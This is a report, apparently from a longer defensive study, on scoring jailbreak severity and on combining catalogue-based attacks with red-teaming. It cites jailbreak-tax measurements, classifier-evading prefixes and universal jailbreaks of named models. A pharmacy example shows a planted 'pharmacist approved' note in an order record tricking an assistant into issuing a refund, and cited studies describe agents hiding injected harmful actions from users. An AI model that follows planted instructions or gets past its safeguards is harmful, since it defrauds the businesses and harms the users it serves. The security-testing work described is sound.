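The same jailbreak can get a much higher rating on one system than on another. Suppose someone posts a role-play prompt on a public forum that gets models to search code for security flaws and write exploits for them. It works on the recruitment assistant from earlier sections, which runs on an older model and finds only flaws that free scanners also find. It also works on a coding agent with a leading model, which can run programs and finds flaws that no other available tool can find.

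| Dimension | Recruitment assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 11 |

The assistant scores 6 in total, half the maximum, but its capability gain of 0 overrides the other points. The same jailbreak scores near the top of the scale for the coding agent, which can carry out most of the attack by itself. Both systems get the same score for ease of discovery because the prompt is public. If only testers with privileged access could find the prompt, that score would fall to 0 and the agent's total would fall to 8, even though the agent itself had not changed.

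Someone has to produce the capability-gain scores by jailbreaking each system, seeing what it can do, and comparing the results with those from other tools, so no catalogue entry could supply them.

### How much capability a jailbreak leaves

The coding agent's score of 3 is based on the assumption that a jailbroken model works about as well as it would without safeguards. Earlier research gave some reason to doubt this, because a model that has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role-play may have less capacity for the task itself. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the "jailbreak tax".

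Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this tax on five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks from bug-bounty reports, government red-teamers and published research to multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly in biology. They compared each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak. A model whose accuracy fell from 80% to 60% when jailbroken would have lost a quarter of its performance.

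Jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but by only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. This is partly because 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker could therefore gain more by jailbreaking a strong model than by using a weaker one that answers freely, and capability gain depends on that comparison.

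The most worrying result came from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically searches for a prefix that gets a request past the classifiers. It evaded Anthropic's deployed biology classifier 92–100% of the time on a set of harmful prompts, and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did not make the model's answers any worse. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

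The average loss may be somewhat larger for real attackers. For each jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best score. An attacker who doesn't know the right answers couldn't pick the best way as reliably.

Multiple-choice questions are also much simpler than a real attack. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task the average loss was 40%. Yet OpenAI's best jailbreak of GPT-5.6, tested with blocking turned off, barely lowered the model's CyberGym score. The loss on long tasks seems to depend heavily on the jailbreak, so a developer would have to measure it for each serious finding.

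### Mozilla's score for breadth

Mozilla's 0DIN bounty programme takes a different approach to severity. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* scores a jailbreaking tactic from 0 to 10 according to how many companies' models it works on, how many subjects it works for and how good the output is:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

The first three variables are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects that the tactic works on, and the last is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's worked example, a tactic that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 0.8, scores 6.95.

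0DIN uses JEF to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month. Breadth matters to a bounty programme because a tactic that works on many products puts more people at risk and means more vendors need a warning. But the formula doesn't account for what attackers could already do without the jailbreak. For example, one of the standard tests is to make a model reproduce text from the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book, which anyone can find in a library.

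JEF's emphasis on breadth can also understate the seriousness of jailbreaking one especially powerful model. Suppose a tactic works on only one of 31 models from five vendors, but on every subject and with perfect output. It would score about 6.5, lower than the tactic in 0DIN's example, even if that model were far more dangerous than the rest. An organisation that runs the model would learn more from a capability-gain score, while JEF would be more useful for deciding which attacks to add to a catalogue.

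### Objections to the new scales

Developers would often be rating their own failures, so they have an incentive to choose low scores, especially now that one jailbreak report has led to a government shutdown. Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level offers some protection, but a developer can still give a capability gain of 0 at the start, and then nothing else affects the level. That score depends on which other tools the developer compares its model with and how hard it tries to get dangerous output from the model.

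Outside checks can reduce this problem. CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, for example, though the public knows its verdict mainly through Anthropic. A developer could also publish its comparisons and let the people who reported the jailbreak score it separately. If the developer and the reporters disagreed on capability gain, others would at least know which experiment to repeat.

The moving baseline is harder to deal with. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. In the invented example, the coding agent's capability gain rating would drop from 3 to 0 if a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, even though that release would give attackers another way to do harm.

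This is defensible if the rating is meant to show how much a repair would help, since fixing the agent would achieve little while attackers could turn to the rival. FAR.AI similarly argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can reach. But if attackers can get the same help by jailbreaking any of three companies' models, each company could, by the same reasoning, point to the other two and score its own jailbreak 0, although fixing all three would make a real difference. Raters should therefore give the date of the rating, the tools they used for comparison, and whether they counted rival models that also need a jailbreak.

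Both scales also cover only cyber operations. Anthropic's cyber classifiers leave out fraud and scams that don't involve malware, so the telephone scam that Microsoft's red team demonstrated would probably fall outside Anthropic's scale. Neither scale covers help with biological weapons, the danger in many of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested.

For most organisations, the larger gap is harm that comes from what a system can access. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not just on the jailbreak technique. The role-play prompt that scored 0 on the recruitment assistant might also get it to reveal applicants' home addresses or send hundreds of false invitations. Neither would give a hacker any new ability, but the firm would have good reason to fix the problem immediately.

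## Whether the two kinds of evidence complement each other

The recruitment firm has a limited budget for finding failures like these. It could spend it on catalogue attacks, on red-teaming, or on some of each. The argument for doing both has four premises:

1. Attack classes recur across systems, so attacks that worked elsewhere are worth trying.
2. A catalogue can't show whether a class works on a given system, so somebody has to test it there.
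3. A red-team exercise with limited time will miss some known classes.
4. Catalogue-based testing and red-teaming miss different things.

If all four premises are true, an organisation that uses only one method will miss failures that the other would have found. That conclusion is fairly weak, because almost any extra test finds something. The organisation needs to know whether it would find more failures by spending a day on the second method than by spending another day on the first. The first two premises only support running catalogue attacks, and the third only shows that red-teaming is incomplete, so the answer depends mostly on the fourth.

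### How far known attacks carry over

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, provide evidence on the first two premises. They ran 19 published attacks on six models, with the same 100 harmful requests and the same judge throughout. Each group of similar attacks had a fixed number of tries per request, and a request counted as jailbroken if any try worked. Some of their results, as percentages of requests jailbroken, were:

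| Attack | Tries per request | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqBreak | 36 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 60 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 2 | 100 | 9 | 44 |
| DSN | 15 | 97 | 30 | 13 | 2 |
| DAN ("do anything now") | 5 | 8 | 57 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain request | 15 | 7 | 22 | 7 | 5 |

SeqBreak, which disguises the harmful request inside a larger template, worked on most requests for every model. Sending each request undisguised 36 times worked for only 6% of requests on Claude Sonnet 4 and 8% on GPT-4o, so repetition doesn't explain SeqBreak's success. This is good evidence for the first premise. But all six models are old by now, and Luo and Han turned off the models' reasoning, so the rates probably don't apply to current systems.

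The results for two attacks, Adaptive and DSN, support the second premise. (Despite its name, Adaptive was static in this test, because the researchers used prompts prepared in advance.) Averaged over all six models, Adaptive worked on 59% of requests and DSN on 55%. But DSN worked on nearly every request to Llama 2 and hardly any to Claude Sonnet 4, while Adaptive failed on Llama 2 and worked on 44% of requests to Claude. An organisation that knew only the averages could not have told which attack threatened its own model.

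On GPT-4o, the famous DAN persona never worked, while repeating the request five times without any attack worked 7% of the time. Luo and Han think DAN probably failed because developers now train models to resist fixed personas. A firm that read about DAN in a catalogue and spent a week defending against it might have achieved nothing.

### What a red team can overlook

*STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming language models, warns that red-teamers who are free to try anything tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if the organisers reward findings that are easy to identify. They then produce clusters of near-identical attacks and leave the areas between them untested.

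A hypothetical example shows how large the blind spots could be. FAR.AI's static test used 23 core strategies. A team that made 100 attempts, picking one of these strategies at random each time, would probably try them all. If it instead spent 80 attempts on five favourites and spread the other 20 at random over the remaining 18, it would miss about six. Most of the others would get only one or two attempts, which is little evidence when the same prompt can fail once and work the next time.

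The organisers' instructions also affect what a team finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that instructions ranged from little more than "make the AI behave badly" to detailed lists of harms within one field. Two exercises that supposedly test the same system for the same harm could have almost nothing in common.

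In an experiment, they then rewrote instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and AISI, for three types of harm at three levels of detail. An AI model followed each of the 45 resulting versions to attack five other models, making 22,500 attacks in all. The attacking model, its method and the judge stayed the same, but success rates still varied with the instructions. Success rates were higher when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. They were also higher for instructions that included examples, and lower for those that included explicit definitions of harm.

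Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can uncover. That seems right, although their experiment measured how often attacks worked rather than which harms the attackers missed. The attackers were AI models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

A firm could measure how much its red team misses. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), a paper on predicting software flaws, describes how researchers plant flaws in a program and count how many the testers find. The recruitment firm could switch off ten protections in a test copy of its assistant, such as the one against hidden instructions in cover letters, without telling the red team which. If the team found seven of the ten gaps, it would presumably miss around 30% of similar real ones, or more if the planted gaps were unusually easy to spot.

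Experienced red-teamers might reply that they already know the published attacks, and many do. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit Microsoft's automated tool with helping the company's red team cover more risks. The private red teams that OpenAI hired for GPT-5.6 also combined expert and automated testing. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this kind of automation blurs the line between red-teaming and benchmarking.

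This is a good reason not to pay for two separate teams. But a red-teamer who knows about an attack still has to run it against this system to find out whether it works, and record that they did. Without a record, the firm can't tell an attack that failed from one that nobody tried.

### Catalogue-based testing alone: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with either random or expert-guided attacks. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This may be because expert red-teamers find jailbreaks that a catalogue misses, but the two organisations' tests also differed in several other ways.

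| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Public models, in June and July 2026 | Versions from before each launch |
| Attacks | 1,500 static combinations of known techniques | Jailbreaks developed by expert red-teamers |
| Access | The API that any developer can use | For GPT-5.6, also the safety monitor's reasoning, the policy wording and live classifier labels |
| Tasks | Chat requests in five domains | Cyber misuse, including long agent tasks |
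| Result | No universal jailbreak of either model | Universal jailbreaks of both, in six hours for GPT-5.5 and often "within hours" for GPT-5.6 |

The difference in versions matters most. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to repair the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, and FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol only after that. Some of FAR.AI's attacks might have worked on the earlier versions, and AISI's jailbreaks might not have worked on the later one. AISI's extra access could also explain part of the gap, since its testers could see why an attempt had failed, while FAR.AI's program didn't have that information.

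The tasks differed too. A long agent task gives an attacker many more chances to influence the model than a chat request with at most one scripted follow-up. AISI also used harmful requests that OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.5, while FAR.AI wrote its own, so a jailbreak that worked on one set could fail on the other.

Repairs probably don't explain the whole difference between AISI's and FAR.AI's results. AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, even after the ones reported earlier had been fixed. It also expected that red-teamers would find similar jailbreaks after launch with more work. The public version probably had universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI didn't find with its static attacks, though nobody has published a test that confirms this.

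The case for GPT-5.5 is less clear, because AISI never managed to check OpenAI's final safeguards.

Model Armor, the defence mentioned earlier, provides cleaner evidence. It stopped every static attack but few of the automated adaptive ones, and differences between versions can't explain the result because both kinds of attack faced the same defence. But a program produced those adaptive attacks, so catalogue-based testing may miss some weaknesses because its attacks are static. An organisation could fill part of that gap by using catalogue entries as starting points for an automated search.

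A developer could settle the question for its own model fairly easily by freezing one version, running the static attacks, and then giving red-teamers the same access and the same harmful requests for a fixed number of hours. Any jailbreak the red-teamers found would be one the static attacks had missed on that version.

### Red-teaming alone: Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

FAR.AI's results for the other two companies suggest the opposite gap. Static attacks built mostly from public techniques produced many universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers argue that both companies could prevent these failures with defences that competitors have already deployed and publicly described.

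If SpaceXAI and Google relied on bespoke red-teaming, it seems to have left many known attacks working. But outsiders don't know what either company tested. The testers may have missed these attacks, or they may have reported them to managers who accepted the risk or planned to fix them in a later release.

The universal jailbreaks for biology that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in any other domain. This suggests that xAI worked on biology first. It doesn't show whether xAI tested only biology or tested every domain and fixed the most dangerous one first.

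The results are therefore strong evidence of gaps in the models' protection, but weaker evidence of gaps in the companies' testing. Running the catalogue would still have been worthwhile, because it would have ruled out the explanation that the companies didn't know about the weaknesses. FAR.AI estimated that finding one universal jailbreak costs less than $300, so neither company could plausibly say it couldn't afford to look.

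### Whether the methods miss different things

Timm and colleagues also found what looks like evidence against the fourth premise. They compared the success rates of their random and expert-guided attacks in each of the five domains for Grok and Gemini, which gave ten pairs of rates. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the ten cases ranked in the same order for both kinds of attack and 0 would mean no relationship. They concluded that expert guidance improves attacks on weak points that random search already exposes, but doesn't reveal different ones.

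Both sets of attacks used the same building blocks, the same harmful requests and the same judge, and even the expert-guided attacks were static and not tailored to any model. The correlation is therefore between two ways of using a catalogue, neither of which was bespoke red-teaming. If it also held for red-teaming in general, an organisation could learn where its system was weak by running a catalogue's attacks at random, and experts would add little except better attacks on the same places.

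The correlation is also across domains, not individual failures. Suppose one method finds ten failures in chemistry and five in cyber, and another finds twenty and ten. Chemistry is the weaker domain by both methods, even if they have no failures in common. A high correlation is a good reason to use low-effort random tests to decide which domains to examine more closely, but it can't show that two methods would find the same failures there.

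#### New attacks from old parts

Someone could argue more generally that most new jailbreaks are old techniques in new combinations. If so, a program that combined the techniques in a good catalogue could eventually produce whatever a red team would invent, and the fourth premise would be false. FAR.AI's study gives this idea some support, since its researchers built hundreds of working jailbreaks mainly from public techniques, and their building blocks can form more than 100 million variants.

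The main difficulty is that hardly anyone can try all 100 million combinations, so knowing all the parts doesn't help much. FAR.AI tested 1,500 variants, equal to about 0.0015% of 100 million. Its expert-guided attacks showed that choosing well makes an enormous difference. A red team that only recombined old techniques would still be useful because of how it chose them.

The claim also needs a stricter definition of "old technique". If a technique can be as broad as "disguise the request", every future jailbreak will count as a recombination, and no new attack could disprove the claim. A fair test would fix the list of techniques on some date, then check whether people could rebuild later attacks from it and whether a model trained to resist the old attacks also resisted the new ones.

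*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a simpler approach, scoring an attack's novelty by its distance from the starting prompts, public benchmarks and known attack families. This helps filter out obvious copies, but an attack could look very different from earlier ones and still work for the same reason.

Recombination also mostly concerns what the attacker writes. No list of jailbreak techniques covers how the recruitment firm passes interviewers' notes to its model, and none would have revealed the outdated video component that Microsoft's red team found. The fourth premise therefore seems strongest for applications with unusual data sources and tools, where red-teamers have the most unpublished weaknesses to find. It is weaker for a plain chatbot, where a well-run catalogue and a program that adapts its attacks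 might find much of what a red team would.

Even if the two methods miss different things, a second red team might complement the first just as well as a catalogue would. After four private red teams had tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI, AISI still expected people to find more jailbreaks. A catalogue has the advantage of costing much less than another team of experts, and its gaps don't depend on which experts are available.

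### Estimating what neither method found

The overlap between two lists of findings from the same system can give a rough estimate of how many failures are on neither list. Ecologists count fish in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch has marks. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes the software version, called the Lincoln Index. One team reviews the code without fixing the flaws it finds, and the developers then count how many of those flaws a second team also finds.

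Suppose catalogue-based testing finds 20 failures in the recruitment assistant, red-teaming finds 15, and six are on both lists. Red-teaming found six of the 20 catalogue findings, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all the assistant's failures, its 15 findings imply a total of 50:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The firm has seen 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 of these, so about 21 would remain undiscovered. The estimate is very rough with numbers this small. One more shared finding would lower the estimated total to 43, and one fewer would raise it to 60.

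#### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that a failure found by one method is as likely as any other to be found by the second. This is often false. Suppose the people who chose the catalogue attacks and the red team read only English, and the assistant has another 30 failures that appear only with CVs in other languages. Neither method finds any of these, so the firm still counts 20, 15 and six and estimates 50 failures, although the true total is 80.

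Many other blind spots would have the same effect. If both methods use the same automated judge, both will overlook the failures it misses. If one manager writes the scope for both, any harm the manager forgot will be missing from both. Failures that are easy to find cause a milder version of the problem, because they increase the overlap and make the firm think it has found most of the failures. An estimate of 50 is therefore better treated as a minimum when the two methods have a lot in common.

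The formula can also overestimate the number of failures, and this is more likely if the fourth premise is true. If the catalogue attacks all go through the chat box and the red team spends most of its time on documents, the two methods will share few findings even if the assistant has few failures. With only one shared finding, the formula would give a total of 300. The firm can reduce this problem by estimating chat and document failures separately, and only where both methods were used to test properly.

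The system also has to stay the same between the two tests. *Vulnerability Forecasting* warns that the index may not be much use if developers change the code quickly, because their changes introduce new flaws. Nobody could use the index to combine FAR.AI's and AISI's results for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had worked to repair the jailbreaks that AISI reported before FAR.AI could find them again.

#### What counts as the same finding

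The estimate depends heavily on how the firm matches findings. If it requires almost identical wording, perhaps only two of the six shared findings will still match, which would raise the estimated total from 50 to 150. If it groups findings by attack class, the lists might shrink to 12 and nine classes with six in common, for an estimated total of 18 vulnerable classes. The firm can't compare that total with the other two, because they estimate individual findings.

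The rule suggested earlier for catalogues treats two attacks as the same if one defence stops both. This rule is easier to apply to a single system. The recruitment firm can try a repair in a test copy and see which attacks stop working. A role-play prompt and an encoded message would count as one finding if both depended on the same unfiltered input.

Timm and colleagues faced a similar problem when they estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak, and they counted some findings as partly the same. They measured the similarity of two attacks by dividing the number of building blocks used in both by the number used in either, ignoring blocks that every attack uses. An attack made of blocks A, B and C and one made of B, C and D share two of four blocks, so their similarity is 0.5.

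Their formula then discounts near-duplicates. For n equally successful attacks, it comes to:

effective number = n² / (sum of the similarities of all pairs, including each attack with itself)

Each pair counts twice in this sum, once in each direction. If ten attacks all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, the sum is 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55, so they count as about 1.8 independent attacks. With a similarity of 0.1, they count as about 5.3.

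This is a useful correction to a headline figure such as the 385 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, which may contain far fewer distinct ideas. But it doesn't show which attacks need separate fixes, because two attacks with no building blocks in common can still exploit the same weakness in a filter.

### Two assistants with the same test results

Both methods could matter less than what the system can do. Suppose two firms run the same catalogue of attacks against their recruitment assistants and get identical results, including six successes from 50 CVs with hidden instructions. The first assistant can only show a recruiter a ranked list, while the second can also search the applicant database, change records and send emails without asking anyone.

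At the first firm, a successful attack moves a candidate up a list that a recruiter will read. At the second, the same hidden line might get the assistant to look up other applicants' addresses and email them to a stranger. A red team would find this difference, and could work out how an attacker might get from the CV to the database. But anyone who read the list of the assistant's tools would also see the danger, and even before running any tests, the second firm could remove much of that danger by requiring a recruiter to approve every email.

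This fits David C's advice to design around what the tools allow. OpenAI also relies partly on such limits, and reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for vetted users.

OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks need dozens or hundreds of steps, which gives its safeguards many chances to stop an attack. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each step, and a single failure ends the attack. An attack with 50 steps would then succeed about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). This is why OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which don't need redesigning at every step. The success rate would be higher if attackers can retry a failed step, or if a prompt that works once tends to keep working.

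Limits have drawbacks, however. A recruiter who has to approve every email saves less time, and OpenAI accepts that its stricter safeguards can inconvenience harmless users. Limits on tools also help little when the text itself is dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon. In that case the developer has to stop the model from answering, or control who can use it, and then test whether attackers can get around those measures.

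The second firm would have to test its new approval step as well. If it reran the catalogue, the assistant would still follow the hidden instructions in six of the 50 CVs, so the score would stay the same even though the emails now needed approval. The firm would learn more by having a red team plant a false invitation among twenty real ones on a busy afternoon and seeing whether the recruiter approved it.

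## Combining catalogue and red-teaming in practice

An organisation that uses both methods has to choose which published attacks to run, where to focus its experts' time and when to test again. For example, a hypothetical online pharmacy has built a customer assistant on a language model it rents from a large developer. The assistant answers questions about orders and medicines, retrieves product leaflets and customer reviews, and can use a tool to refund up to £60.

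A customer might jailbreak the assistant to get money they aren't owed, or to learn how to take a medicine in a dangerous way. Strangers can also attack it by writing reviews that it may read while helping someone else.

### Choosing and adapting published attacks

The cycle starts each month when the pharmacy's security lead collects new reports from MITRE ATLAS, CERT/CC's advisories, scanner updates and the model developer's notices. Suppose 40 reports come in before the first round of tests.

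The lead drops twelve attacks that need access to the model's weights, six that need image uploads, which the assistant doesn't accept, and four that repeat others on the list. That leaves 18. She writes down why she dropped each one, because some of the reasons won't last. If the pharmacy later lets customers send photos of damaged parcels, the six image attacks go back on the list.

She can also use the reports to decide what to test first. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, analysed attacks from a public competition. Attacks that had beaten more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse didn't hold. The pharmacy should therefore start with attacks that have beaten a more robust model than its own.

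The team then adapts the 18 attacks. It writes several new wordings for each one and replaces the published requests with ones that matter to a pharmacy, such as a refund for an order that never existed. It also works out how each attack could reach the model. Text enters through chat messages, retrieved documents and the refund tool. The tool returns the order record, which includes the reason for the return that the customer typed into a form. This route is easy to overlook, and Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes treat tool results as more authoritative than the user's own messages.

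| Attack class | Chat messages | Retrieved documents | Refund tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Catalogue | Catalogue | Catalogue |
| Encoding and translation | Catalogue | Catalogue | Catalogue |
| Gradual escalation | Catalogue and bespoke | Can't apply | Can't apply |
| Planted instructions | Can't apply | Catalogue and bespoke | Bespoke |
| False claims about an order | Bespoke | Can't apply | Bespoke |

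A scanner can send the chat attacks with little extra work. For the other two columns, the team has to load its attacks into test copies of the review database and the order system.

The team should judge refund attacks from the payment log, because the assistant's reply may hide what happened. In the competition that CAISI analysed, participants usually had to make an agent both carry out a harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final message (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each of the 13 models.

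### Dividing 100 hours

The pharmacy has 100 hours for the first round, and might divide them like this:

| Work | Hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports and adapting attacks | 15 | Published attacks rarely ask for anything a pharmacy would worry about |
| Running them and checking results | 15 | The scanner does the repetitive part, but a pharmacist has to judge medical answers |
| Red-teaming the refund tool and order records | 30 | The pharmacy built these itself, so no catalogue covers them, and each success costs money |
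| Red-teaming reviews and leaflets | 15 | Strangers can write reviews, but the team has published attacks to start from |
| Retesting after repairs | 15 | The team has to rerun each attack many times and try to get around the repair |
| Saving tests and writing reports | 10 | The next round will cost less if the team can rerun this one |

Red-teaming gets 45 hours because so much of this system is unusual. If the assistant only answered questions from a fixed set of leaflets, the pharmacy would do better to spend most of those hours on a larger catalogue run.

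The team should also be ready to change the plan. If it finds three unrelated ways to get false refunds in 10 hours on the refund tool, it would probably find more in another 20, but the pharmacy would be better off redesigning the tool first and then attacking the new version.

### A failure that only one method finds

In the catalogue run, the assistant gives dangerous dosing advice in several less widely spoken languages, though it refuses the same requests in English. The model sometimes answers these requests in any language, but the pharmacy's output filter catches the answers only in English. Translation is a well-known attack class, so the scanner tried every request in twelve languages. The red-teamers could have found this failure but didn't look for it. They all worked in English and spent most of their 45 hours on refunds.

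The red team finds a failure in how the assistant reads order records. A tester asks for a refund on an opened medicine, and the assistant refuses because a pharmacist has to approve it. The tester notices that the refusal quotes the reason he gave on the returns form. He submits a new return, stating on the form that a pharmacist has already approved it. The assistant reads this in the order record, treats it as a staff note and issues the refund. No catalogue could have listed this attack, because it depends on how one pharmacy lays out its records, and the tester only thought of it after reading the refusal.

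The two failures need different repairs. For refunds, the pharmacy changes its payment software to check an approval field that only pharmacists can edit. Ordinary code enforces this rule whatever the model outputs, so a programmer can verify it with a software test. Extending the output filter to more languages only makes dangerous answers less likely, so the team has to measure the improvement over many attempts. It also has to check that patients who speak those languages can still get ordinary advice.

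The pharmacy then turns each finding into a repeatable test. Timm and colleagues recommend turning jailbreaks found by red-teamers into reusable templates for later evaluations. The pharmacy also keeps each jailbreak's exact wording and the test conditions.

Finally, the pharmacy reports the findings that others could use. It tells the model's developer about the dosing answers, since other customers of the same model may have no filter. The order-record flaw is specific to its own system, but other shops probably also mix customers' text with staff notes, so it sends MITRE a general description. According to Cunningham and Dotter, MITRE has made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies for ATLAS. MITRE and its partners have also written scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and plan to release the code. One firm's report could eventually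 become a test that other firms can run.

### How real organisations turn attacks into tests

#### Mozilla's 0DIN

Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, already turns some of the new attacks on AI systems that researchers report into repeatable tests, packaged as probes for a scanner built on garak. According to Mozilla's announcement, *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the free version has 179 community probes covering 35 families of vulnerability, plus six exclusively from the bounty programme. Paying customers get nearly 500 probes for attacks that 0DIN hasn't yet made public.

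A firm that uses only the free scanner therefore misses most of the newest attacks, which developers have had the least time to stop. Mozilla plans to move more probes into the free set as it discloses them. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing an attack before anyone can fix it would help attackers. But every customer who receives an undisclosed probe could leak it.

The scanner runs against anything with a prompt interface, so the pharmacy could test its chat box on the first day. It would still have to build its own tests for reviews and order records.

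#### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, an AI security company, collects new attacks by holding competitions. Its platform, the Arena, has more than 23,000 red-teamers, according to the company's *Test Safety at Scale*. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, which included shopping assistants, coding agents and agents that operate a computer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the task was easier than most real attacks.

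The researchers then picked 2,679 of the successful attacks to make a benchmark. An earlier Arena competition had produced the Agent Red-Teaming benchmark (Center for AI Safety, *Prophet Arena*). In both cases, people designed the attacks adaptively, but the resulting catalogue was static and started to go out of date as soon as developers could train against it. Dziemian and colleagues see this as a serious problem for all security benchmarks, and aim to hold a new competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. In October 2026 the company relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 challenge (Gray Swan, *Latest News*).

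In December 2026 Gray Swan also launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, where attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

These numbers aren't directly comparable to the competition's, because the 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 74% of the time (1 − 0.915^15). Google's newer model therefore seems to have improved by much more than the fall from 8.5% to 2.3% suggests, although the two tests may not have used equally difficult attacks.

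#### A taxonomy from a student challenge

Red-teaming can also improve the categories in a catalogue. *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, describes a challenge at Sapienza University of Rome in which 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The 1,364 conversations included 185 successful attacks. The researchers refined existing classifications using patterns they saw in these conversations. The resulting taxonomy has seven families, divided into dozens of techniques.

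The most successful of the seven attack families, at 17.2%, was "data poisoning", which here means feeding the model false premises or bad examples during the conversation. Encoding was the least successful, at 9.4%. The old "do anything now" prompts worked in 7 of 22 conversations, though they never worked on GPT-4o in Luo and Han's tests. A firm that runs a small model shouldn't drop an attack from its list just because the largest developers have stopped it.

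Giarrusso and colleagues also tried using the taxonomy for defence. They asked GPT-5 to spot the jailbreak attempts in 91 of the successful conversations, and its detection rate rose from 65.9% to 78.0% when they included the taxonomy in its instructions. This is encouraging, but all 91 conversations contained jailbreaks. A detector that simply flagged more conversations, including harmless ones, would also have scored higher, and the pharmacy would turn away honest customers if it used one.

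### A frontier developer and a small firm

A frontier developer has to defend its model against every kind of user, and a known attack that still works may affect thousands of products. The developer can afford to run very large catalogues against each new version, hire experts to look for weaknesses the catalogues miss, and retrain the model when the experts find one.

The pharmacy can't retrain a model it rents, and has little reason to repeat tests the developer and outside researchers have already done. It can change the assistant's instructions, documents, tools and permissions, which nobody else will test. It can also choose a different model. CAISI found that models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded against them, and that more capable models weren't consistently safer. For a small firm, choosing a robust model may prevent more jailbreaks than 100 hours of testing.

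This changes if the pharmacy downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. No developer would then be filtering requests or watching for misuse. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said firms in this position want to know that a model has reasonable alignment built in, according to iAfrica. The pharmacy would have to take over part of the developer's job, including broad catalogue tests of the model itself, and 100 hours would no longer be enough.

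#### What European rules and official guidance require

European rules also treat the two organisations very differently. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice on how to meet these duties. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, though the duties are law.

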